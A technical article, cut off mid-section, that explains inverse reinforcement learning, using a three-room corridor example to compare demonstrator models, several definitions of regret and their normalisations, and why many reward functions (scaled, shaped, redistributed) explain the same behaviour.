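# Regret and Reward Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

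## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

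The method is attractive wherever people can do a task well but cannot say exactly what they are optimising. Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a driver trades off many desiderata at once, and that it may be difficult to write down how much weight each should get. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds examples from outside robotics, such as a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health economist who wants to know how physicians balance risk and benefit when they choose treatments. In all of these cases, researchers have a record of situations and choices, but it does not include the rewards.

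### The forward problem

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities τ(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward received now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

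A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the discounted sum of the rewards along that trajectory is its return. Since both the policy and the environment can be random, what matters is the average:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A very small MDP is enough for most of what follows. An agent stands in a corridor and enters one of three rooms, A, B or C, and the episode ends. The reward is 10 for room A, 6 for room B and 0 for room C, so the reward function is the list (10, 6, 0). A policy here is three probabilities, one for each room. An agent that enters A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2 has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8.

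That calculation multiplies how often each thing happens by what it pays and adds up the results. The same trick works in every MDP, however long the trajectories. The occupancy measure of a policy, written η^π, is a list with one entry for each possible transition (s, a, s'). Each entry is the total discounted probability of that transition over the whole run:

η^π(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s')

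To get from here to the return, write the expectation in J(π) as a sum over time steps and, within each time step, over transitions. Then swap the two sums. The reward of a transition does not depend on when it occurs, so it comes outside the sum over time, and what remains inside is exactly η^π. Hence

J(π) = η^π · R

where the dot is an inner product: multiply entry by entry and add. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this splits the evaluation of a policy into two steps. The first turns the policy into an occupancy measure and makes no use of the reward at all. The second is linear in the reward. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function anyone could write down, and that a mistake in the reward of some transition affects the return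 of a policy only in proportion to how much that policy uses the transition. (Kang multiplies the occupancy measure by 1 − γ, so that its entries sum to one. This shrinks every return by the same factor and changes nothing else.)

One more quantity is needed. The optimal Q-function, Q⋆(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the recursion

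Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max_b Q⋆(s', b) ]

where the expectation is over the next state s' and b ranges over the actions available there. In the corridor there is no "ever after", so the Q-values are simply 10, 6 and 0.

### Behaviour in, reward out

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding a reward function R̂ that best explains either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories. The learner receives the policy or trajectories, along with an MDP with the reward removed.

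In practice, a learner that works from trajectories rather than the complete policy faces sampling error, because the number of trajectories is finite and usually small. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms take the complete policy as input, and only the third works from trajectories, which they considered the more realistic case. Theorists still tend to assume that the learner has the complete policy. This assumption is generous but useful, because no number of trajectories from the same agent in the same environment can reveal anything about the reward that the complete policy does not.

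A reward function explains behaviour only together with a rule that maps the reward to what the agent does. Given such a rule, the learner inverts it to infer the reward from the behaviour. The rule is the demonstrator model (Skalse and Abate call it the "behavioural model"), and nearly all IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

### Three models of the demonstrator

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator is optimal. It takes only actions that maximise Q⋆:

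π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max_b Q⋆(s, b)

In the corridor, an optimal agent enters A every time. This model is simple but brittle, because one recorded visit to room B rules out the true reward (10, 6, 0). A learner that assumes the agent is optimal must then look for a reward under which B is at least as good as A.

People make mistakes, so later work softened the rule. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the likelihood of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value. An agent that behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational:

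π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

This is the softmax function applied to the optimal Q-values, where β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal agent. Some authors call β the temperature and others use that word for 1/β, but here a higher β means less noise. With β = 1 the agent in the corridor enters A about 98% of the time. With β = 0.1 it enters A 49% of the time, B 33% and C 18%. The agent makes worse mistakes less often, so how often it enters B or C is evidence of how much it values those rooms.

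The third model is maximum causal entropy (MCE), which Brian Ziebart introduced. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL. Here the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

J_MCE(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when it picks uniformly at random, and α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this objective is again a softmax,

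π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b) / α)

but over a different Q-function, in which a smoother quantity replaces the maximum over next actions:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s', b) / α) ]

For a single choice, as in the corridor, Q_soft and Q⋆ are the same, and an MCE agent with α = 10 is indistinguishable from a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 0.1. Over several steps, the two kinds of agent can behave differently. Suppose one door leads to a hall with two further rooms worth 10 each, and another leads to a hall with one room worth 10 and one worth nothing. Both doors have the same optimal Q-value, so a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses them equally often. An MCE agent with α = 1 values the first hall at 10 + log 2, about 10.7, and the second at barely more than 10. If discounting is negligible, it picks the first door about two times in three,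 because it can then enter either room without losing reward. Skalse and Abate give the everyday example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections they might miss.

The "causal" in the name matters when the environment is random. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the sum of the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the environment's transitions. A model that rewards the whole sum describes an agent that favors risky actions because they produce more varied trajectories. Causal entropy includes only the entropy of the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer also explain that the model is popular because it gives every action a nonzero probability, so human mistakes in the recordings can't make the algorithm fail.

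Econometricians derived the same equations from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the agent maximises reward plus a private shock to each option. The researcher cannot see these shocks, and the agent places no value on randomness itself. Kang proves that the two accounts give identical choice probabilities if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail) of matching scale. Even unlimited data on states and actions therefore cannot distinguish an agent that randomises on purpose from one that responds to hidden shocks. The choice of demonstrator model is thus partly a convention, and people follow none of the three models exactly.

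### Why not copy the behaviour?

If the recordings show someone doing the task well, a learner could imitate that person without inferring a reward, and for some purposes it should. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to the next car. Gleave and Toyer recall a result, going back to Abbeel and Ng, that an imitator whose expected discounted feature totals match the demonstrator's earns exactly the demonstrator's return, whatever the weights are. This follows from the linearity of J. Skalse and Abate accept that when the goal is imitation, it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred reward is what the demonstrator really wanted.

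A policy, however, is specific to its environment. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy its transitions are, can make a learned policy useless, whereas the reward function still applies and a planner can use it to compute a new policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that relies on this to guide self-driving vehicles in environments absent from the demonstrations, using reward functions learned from expert drivers. The argument is sound for the true reward, but it applies to a learned reward R̂ only if R̂ is also correct in the situations that arise in the new environment. Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards that fit the same demonstrations can disagree in states that no demonstration visited.

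Others want to know the reward itself. The health economist wants to know what risks the physicians accept, which a table of their decisions does not show directly. Ramachandran and Amir mention poker programs that could play better against imperfect human opponents by learning what those opponents value, including which hands they prefer. For these uses the recovered reward function must be correct, and predicting every decision in the data is not enough.

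A learner that recovers the reward can also outperform its teacher. In the corridor, the Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 0.1 earns about 6.9, and so does a perfect imitator. A learner that recovers (10, 6, 0) from the same recordings and optimises it enters A every time and earns 10. Arora and Doshi describe a similar case, the best-known early success of IRL, in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used those preferences in reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

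### The benchmark setting, and three rooms

Researchers can't check a learned reward against the true reward of a real driver or physician, because nobody knows the true one. They therefore test IRL algorithms on benchmarks where the evaluator knows the true reward and the learner does not. In a typical example, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew a reward for each state from a Gaussian distribution. Their artificial demonstrators were either reinforcement learners stopped a little short of the optimal policy or agents that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The IRL algorithms saw these agents' trajectories but not the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir then scored each algorithm on the distance between its reward function and the true one, and on how much true return its policy lost.

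The second kind of score compares the policies by their value under the true reward. Arora and Doshi prefer it to comparing reward functions number by number, but add that it requires knowing the true reward, so it can only be used to test a method during development. A benchmark result can show that an algorithm tends to do well on problems like those in the benchmark, but not that the reward function it inferred from a thousand hours of motorway driving is correct.

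The corridor can also serve as a benchmark. Suppose the evaluator sets the true rewards for rooms A, B and C to R = (10, 6, 0) and uses an optimal demonstrator, which always enters A. The learner knows that the demonstrator is optimal, sees unlimited demonstrations, and returns R̂ = (10, 0, 6). This explains the data perfectly, since an optimal agent with reward R̂ would also always enter A. If the demonstrator had been Boltzmann-rational, the learner could have inferred the order of B and C, because the demonstrator would have entered B more often than C. Whether R̂ counts as a good reward function depends on how the evaluator judges it. An agent that acts on R̂ enters A and collects the full 10, so an evaluator who measures only true return would find no error, but one who compares R̂ with R would see that it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

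## What does regret measure, and which versions are in use?

The L2 distance, the usual measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one, can give a worse score to a reward that leads to the right choices than to one that ranks the options wrongly. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of rewards. In the corridor, R = (10, 6, 0) and R̂ = (10, 0, 6) differ by 6 in two places, so the distance between them is √72, or about 8.49. Suppose a second learner returns (20, 12, 0), the true reward doubled. Its distance from R is √136, or about 11.66. But doubling a reward doubles the return of every policy, so an agent that acts on (20, 12, 0) chooses exactly as it would under R, whichever doors are open, whereas R̂ ranks rooms B and C in the wrong order.

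A small distance between two rewards also doesn't guarantee that they lead to similar behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how to compare reward functions, points out that a reward scaled down far enough lies very close to its own negative. For example, the rewards (0.01, 0.006, 0) and (−0.01, −0.006, 0) are only 0.023 apart, yet an agent with the first enters A and an agent with the second enters C.

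Experiments also show that a smaller weight error doesn't always mean a smaller loss of return. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim ran several IRL algorithms on gridworlds (maps of square cells that an agent crosses one step at a time). They reported the L2 error of the learned weights and how much true return the resulting policy lost. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 weights, maximum margin planning had a weight error of 0.85 but lost 10.74 in return, while maximum entropy IRL had a weight error of 6.05 but lost only 0.33. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a distribution with mean zero and variance 0.1, so a learner that ignored the data and set all 36 weights to zero would have had a weight error of about 1.9, far lower than that of maximum entropy IRL.

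Part of the trouble is scale, which roboticists often remove by comparing only the directions of the two weight vectors. They call the cosine of the angle between the vectors the alignment, and it equals 1 for a reward and its double. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that two estimates with the same alignment can still lose different amounts of reward. Its example is a car-like robot that trades off path length against jerkiness. The user gives both a weight of 0.5, and two learners estimate (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both estimates have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. In one scene, the robot loses 0.08 of reward with the first estimate and 0.52 with the second. After the goal moves, it loses 0.17 with the first and nothing with the second.

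Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss has no upper limit unless alignment is exactly 1, however close to 1 it is. This is a worst case over planning problems in which the features of two trajectories may differ by any amount, so we can infer little from it about a typical problem. Their simulations of three robot tasks give better evidence about typical problems. Across these tasks, the average correlation between alignment and the share of achievable reward the robot collected was only 0.41 to 0.45.

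### The return that a learned reward costs

Regret skips the comparison of numbers and measures what the errors cost. Let an agent optimise R̂, call the resulting policy π̂, and subtract its true return from the best true return:

Regret(R̂) = max_π J(π) − J(π̂), where π̂ maximises Ĵ

Here Ĵ is the return under the learned reward. In the open corridor, π̂ enters A and collects 10, the best possible return, so the regret of (10, 0, 6) is 0. The regret of (20, 12, 0) is also 0.

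It helps to see how an error of 8.49 can cost nothing. Write π⋆ for the policy that is best under R, then add and subtract the learned returns of both policies:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Each outer bracket is the error in one policy's value, which equals the expected discounted sum of the reward errors along that policy's trajectories. So regret depends only on errors in places that one of the two policies visits. R̂ has the wrong values for B and C, but neither policy goes there. With (20, 12, 0), the value for A is wrong too, but the outer brackets are −10 and +10, so they cancel. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the link between value error and reward errors along trajectories to bound regret in a new environment.

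Researchers have scored learned rewards by the policies they produce since Ng and Russell (2000). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) compares the learner's true return with the demonstrator's. It guarantees a policy whose true return is at most ε below the demonstrator's, even though the algorithm may never recover the true reward. This is weaker than a guarantee of low regret because the demonstrator need not be optimal. A perfect imitator of the Boltzmann-rational agent that earns about 6.9 in the corridor has a loss of 0 by Abbeel and Ng's measure but a regret of 3.1. A learner that always enters A has a loss of −3.1 by the same measure and a regret of 0.

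Ramachandran and Amir compared the learner with the optimum. They called the lost return "policy loss" and defined it state by state:

Policy loss = ‖V⋆ − V^π‖_p

V⋆(s) is the best expected return from state s, V^π(s) is the return from s under the learner's policy, and the norm combines the shortfalls from all states into one number. The experiments use the sum of the shortfalls. This sum weights every state equally, including those where the agent never starts, and has more terms in a larger MDP. The definition with J avoids both effects by averaging over the start distribution.

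Levine, Popović and Koltun called the version with J "expected value difference" in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). Some of their demonstrators acted randomly, according to a maximum entropy model, but they scored each learned reward by its optimal deterministic policy. They argued that scoring random policies would have been unfair to algorithms that do not assume the maximum entropy model. Expected value difference, policy loss and regret are closely related, so a reader has to check the formula to know which one a paper reports.

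It is also possible to say where along a trajectory the loss occurs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* splits regret into "immediate regrets", one for each state the agent passes through:

J(π⋆) − J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V⋆(sₜ) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

This holds because Q⋆ is the reward of the current step plus γ times V⋆ at the next state. The second part cancels against the next term of the sum, and repeating this at each step leaves only V⋆ at the start minus the collected rewards. For example, suppose a hall leads to one room worth 10 and one worth nothing, and there is no discounting. An agent that enters the hall and then the empty room has no immediate regret for the first choice, because it could still reach the room worth 10, and an immediate regret of 10 for the second. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement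 Learning* (2025) uses this split to choose the starting state for the next demonstration, by estimating how much a demonstration from each state would reveal about the immediate regrets.

In online learning, "regret" means a different quantity: the sum of a learner's losses over all rounds, including those in which it is still learning. An agent that tries C, then B, then enters A from then on has a cumulative regret of 10 + 4 = 14, no matter how long it continues, but its final policy has a regret of 0 in the sense used here. An agent that enters B every time has a regret of 4, and its cumulative regret grows by 4 each round. IRL evaluations usually concern the learner's final policy, so the sum in J is over the steps of a single run, not over attempts at learning. In a third sense, regret is part of a model of how people compare two pieces of behaviour.

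### Ties and the all-zero reward

The definition of regret above has a gap. R̂ may have several optimal policies, and these may earn different true returns.

The reward (0, 0, 0) is the extreme case. Every policy earns 0 under it, so every policy is optimal, and the regret can be anything from 0 to 10 depending on how the solver breaks ties. A solver that takes the first room on its list enters A, and the regret is 0 even though the learner has learned nothing. If the list is reversed, the same solver enters C and the regret is 10. A solver that picks a room at random earns 5.33 on average, for an average regret of 4.67.

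A sensible algorithm could return the zero reward. Choi and Kim point out that the observed policy is optimal under any constant reward, so the zero reward fits every demonstration an optimal agent could give. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational agent do rule it out in the corridor, because under the zero reward that agent would enter all three rooms equally often.

One remedy is to assume the worst about ties:

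Worst-case regret(R̂) = max over all π̂ that maximise Ĵ of [ max_π J(π) − J(π̂) ]

The worst-case regret of the zero reward is 10, whatever the solver does. This measure can be harsh, since the learned reward (10, 10, 0) has a worst-case regret of 4, while an agent that tossed a coin between the two rooms would lose only 2 on average. But if the evaluator lets the solver choose among policies that tie under the learned reward, the score depends partly on the solver.

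Regret is not a smooth function of the reward, even when ties are resolved by the worst case. The rewards (0.001, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001) are both almost zero, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 10. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the same pattern in robot planning, where the reward the robot collects can stay flat over a region as the estimated weights change, and then jump. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a regret of 0 how close the learned reward is to a jump.

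### When room A is closed

The corridor example comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). There too, the agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the user's least favourite destination.

The definition of regret in a changed environment is the same as before, except that every return refers to the new transition probabilities and start distribution, which the prime marks:

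Transfer regret(R̂) = max_π J′(π) − J′(π̂′), where π̂′ maximises Ĵ′

The agent plans again in the new environment using the old learned reward, since its old policy would lead it to a locked door. With A closed, the best available return is 6. The agent enters C and earns 0, so the regret of R̂ rises from 0 to 6 even though R̂ has not changed. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this loss as one of several that a learned reward can incur. Which loss matters depends on the application. For imitation they use the gap between the learner's return and the demonstrator's, and for an application that needs the reward itself they use the L2 distance.

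Levine and colleagues already scored their algorithms this way. They computed the expected value difference in the environment that produced the demonstrations and in four other random environments. They expected algorithms that had picked the wrong features to do badly in the other environments even if they did well in the original one.

### What should the evaluator divide by?

A loss of 6 means little without knowing what was at stake. If the evaluator measured rewards in cents instead of dollars, the same mistake would cost 600. Normalised regret removes the units by dividing by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns:

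Normalised regret(R̂) = ( max_π J(π) − J(π̂) ) / ( max_π J(π) − min_π J(π) )

Normalised regret lies between 0 and 1. With A closed, returns range from 0 to 6, so the normalised regret of R̂ is 6/6 = 1.0, which means no policy could have done worse. An evaluator who still divided by the open corridor's range of 10 would get 0.6 and miss this.

Two other denominators are common. Wilde and Alonso-Mora define relative regret by dividing by the best achievable reward, and note that this needs a correction if rewards can be both positive and negative. Gleave and colleagues bound regret by a multiple of the true reward's L2 norm over all transitions. We can compare the three by adding 100 to the true value of every room. Each episode consists of one choice, so the differences in value between policies stay the same, and the agent with R̂ still loses 6 when A is closed.

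| The loss of 6, divided by | R = (10, 6, 0) | R = (110, 106, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| range of returns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| best return | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| L2 size of the reward | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The extra 100 affects every row except the first. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that an evaluator wants to know how much reward the agent lost relative to the range between the most and the least it could have earned. When the reward is very large but this range is very small, a bound based on the reward's size permits even the worst possible policy. Rewards that no policy can reach have the same effect. If the closed room A were worth 1,000, its value would increase the denominator, and the loss of 6 would look like 0.6%.

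One practical advantage of dividing by the size is that the evaluator can calculate it from the reward alone. The range also depends on the transition probabilities and the start distribution, so it is unknown for the unseen environments that Gleave and colleagues wanted their guarantee to cover.

Dividing regret by the range can also mislead, because it exaggerates small mistakes when the options are close in value. If only two rooms are open and they are worth 10.00 and 9.99, an agent that picks the second has a normalised regret of 1, though it loses only 0.01. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), on learning how a person weighs competing priorities, instead divides the mean regret over many decisions by the mean range. Suppose a learner makes no mistake in a decision with a range of 10 and the worst mistake in a decision with a range of 0.1. The average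 of the two normalised regrets is 0.5, but the ratio of the averages is about 0.01, because little was at stake in the second decision. The paper also reports a worst-case score, the largest regret on any input divided by the largest range on any input. These two maxima may come from different inputs.

If all policies earn the same return, the regret and the range are both 0, so the fraction is undefined. Skalse and colleagues replace the denominator with 1 in their experiments, which makes the fraction 0. In their theorems, they instead multiply the other side of the inequality by the range, which avoids the division.

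### Pairs of policies that the learned reward ranks wrongly

All the versions so far assume that the agent finds an optimal policy for R̂. Reinforcement learning often stops short of that. An evaluator may therefore want to know how much true return an agent could lose by moving from any policy to one that R̂ rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues use this version:

All-pairs regret(R̂) = max { J(π₁) − J(π₂) : Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) }

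One version of regret is the true return of policy π₁ minus that of policy π₂, divided by the range of true returns. The regret of an optimal policy is the special case in which π₁ is optimal for the true reward R and π₂ is optimal for the learned reward R̂.

In the open corridor, let π₂ always enter C, which gives it a return of 6 under R̂. Let π₁ enter A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its return under R̂ is also 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so an agent with R̂ is indifferent between them. Under the true reward, π₁ earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 and π₂ earns 0. The loss of 8.4 is 0.84 of the range, and no other pair loses more. If π₁ enters A slightly less often, R̂ ranks π₂ strictly above π₁, and the loss is still almost 8.4.

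The same learned reward in the same corridor therefore has a regret of 0 by one definition and 0.84 by another. The all-pairs version detects the swap of B and C even with no door closed. It also gives the zero reward a definite normalised regret of 1, because that reward treats all policies as equal and so permits a move from the best policy to the worst. The doubled reward still gets 0, since it ranks every pair correctly.

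The drawback is that the worst pair may be one that no training run would produce. An optimiser that starts from the 60/40 policy with R̂ will tend to enter A more often and is unlikely to end up at C. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures. They prove their theorems linking distance to regret for this definition, but in their experiments they computed regret from optimal policies only, averaging the normalised regret of acting on each reward when the other is true.

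### Counting the entropy bonus

For a maximum causal entropy agent, the matching version of regret includes the entropy bonus in both terms:

Regularised suboptimality(π) = max_π′ J_MCE(π′) − J_MCE(π)

In the open corridor with α = 10, the policy that maximises J_MCE for the true reward enters A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The policy that maximises it for R̂ has the last two probabilities swapped. The two policies are equally random, so they get the same bonus, but the second visits C too often and B too rarely, and so scores 0.89 lower on the true reward. The mistake about B and C now causes regret because a random agent visits every room.

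Regularised suboptimality can also penalise a policy that earns the maximum reward. An agent that always enters A collects 10 and no entropy bonus, while the best achievable value of J_MCE is about 17.1, so its regularised suboptimality is about 7.1. This is a real shortfall if the designer wants randomness. But if the entropy term only models a demonstrator's mistakes, the designer has no reason to want them reproduced and should score the policy with J.

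### Regret when nobody knows the true reward

Outside a benchmark, no one can compute any of these quantities, since they all contain R. A Bayesian learner can average over its uncertainty instead. It has a posterior, a probability distribution P over rewards given the data, and the expected regret of a policy is

E_{R∼P}[ max_π′ J_R(π′) − J_R(π) ]

where J_R is the return under reward R. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected policy loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean of the reward. For expected regret the argument takes two steps. The first term does not depend on π, so minimising regret means maximising the average of J_R(π). Since return is linear in the reward, that average equals the return of π under the average reward. For example, suppose A is closed and the learner gives (10, 6, 0) a probability of 0.7 and (10, 0, 6) a probability of 0.3.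 The mean reward is (10, 4.2, 1.8), so the learner enters B. Its expected regret is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and its actual regret is either 0 or 6.

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can be a poor estimate of the reward. They built a chain of five states in which one action tends to move the agent to the right and the other sends it back to the left end. The true reward was 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and the demonstrator always took the first action. The posterior mean made the second action optimal at the left end, which contradicts the demonstrations, even though the prior was centred on the true reward. The most probable reward gave the demonstrator's policy. The example shows that the policy with the lowest expected regret can have positive regret under the true reward, even when the policy from another estimate based on the same data has none. This is consistent with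 Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average over the posterior, because the posterior here still gave weight to rewards that disagree with the demonstrations.

A learner without a posterior can choose the policy whose largest regret over all feasible rewards is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli propose. Suppose the learner has seen an optimal agent enter A, knows only that each room is worth between 0 and 10, and then finds A closed. The demonstrations don't show how B and C compare, so either could be worth 10 and the other 0. Always entering B risks a regret of 10, while tossing a fair coin between B and C limits the expected regret to 5, the lowest limit any policy can achieve.

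## Why do many reward functions explain the same behaviour?

A learner can watch an optimal agent enter room A any number of times and still not know whether B or C is worth more. This problem is older than the name IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal policies.

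### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal when the reward depends only on the state. Write R as a list with one number per state. Let P_π be the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities when the agent follows the demonstrator's deterministic policy π, and let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The values of the states under π satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so

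V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. A policy is optimal if no switch to another action in any single state would improve it. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the next states matter, and the requirement is P_πV ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

where the inequality must hold for every state. Everything to the left of R is known, so this is just a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. If R is zero everywhere, every line is 0 ≥ 0. The zero reward therefore passes for any policy in any environment.

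A two-state MDP shows how little the inequalities can rule out. In each of the states s1 and s2, the agent can stay or switch, both actions always succeed, and γ = 0.9. The demonstrator moves from s1 to s2 and then stays there. Staying in s2 forever is worth R(s2)/(1 − 0.9) = 10R(s2), so following this behaviour from s1 is worth R(s1) + 9R(s2). Moving to s2 and staying there is optimal if 10R(s2) ≥ R(s1) + 9R(s2), which simplifies to R(s2) ≥ R(s1). The reward pairs (R(s1), R(s2)) = (0, 1), (0, 1000), (−5, −4) and (0, 0) therefore all explain the behaviour.

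The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the data under the assumed demonstrator model. Here it is half of a plane. If the feasible set contains more than one reward function even with unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

The set grows further if the reward may depend on the action. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator did in that state, and 0 for anything else, then explains any deterministic policy. This is only guaranteed to work if the reward for matching the demonstrator is the same in every state, although Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive rewards would do. Suppose a demonstrator stays put in both states, and the reward for staying is 0.01 in s1 and 1,000 in s2. An agent in s1 would then do better to move to s2.

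### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Some rewards are in the feasible set only because the demonstrations don't provide enough information to rule them out. Others would be in the set whatever the agent did, because they rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve this ranking.

The simplest way to change a reward function without changing how it ranks policies is to multiply it by a positive constant, as when (10, 6, 0) became (20, 12, 0). Multiplying by zero would make all policies tie, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

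The second is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and set

R′(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over the first T steps of a trajectory, the added rewards come to

Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The sum telescopes: the first step contributes +γΦ(s₁), the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only the two ends are left. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. What remains is −Φ(s₀), and averaging over start states gives

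J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The agent can't influence its start state, so every policy loses the same amount. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, because the cancellation happens on each trajectory separately, however likely it is.

In the two-state MDP, let Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 5, and let the true reward be 1 for every step that begins in s2.

| Transition | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
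|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| s2 to s1 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| s2 to s2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that starts in s1, moves to s2 and comes straight back collects an extra 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. If it stays in s2 instead, it collects an extra 4.5 on the first step and −0.5 on every later step. The discounted total for the later steps is 0.9 × (−0.5)/(1 − 0.9) = −4.5, which cancels the initial 4.5. The discounted sum of the added rewards is zero on every infinite path from s1 and −5 on every infinite path from s2.

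The true and shaped rewards seem to describe agents with different preferences. Starting from s1, moving to s2 and staying there earns 9 under either reward. Under the true reward, all of this comes from time spent in s2, whereas under the shaped reward, half comes from entering s2. The shaped reward also heavily penalises leaving s2.

We can also use the optimal values, 9 for s1 and 10 for s2, as the potential. The shaped reward is then 0 for each optimal action and −0.9 for each of the others, so an agent that maximised only its next shaped reward would behave optimally. This is why Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

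Adding the same constant c to every reward is also a case of shaping if the process never ends, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a process that does end, γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. All three rooms in the corridor are terminal, so shaping can only add the same number to each, as when (10, 6, 0) became (110, 106, 100). Without this requirement, and with γ = 0.9, a potential of 20 on room C would add 18 to its reward and make it the best room.

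The third change is S'-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues define as any change that preserves the expected reward of each state and action:

E[R′(s, a, s')] = E[R(s, a, s')]

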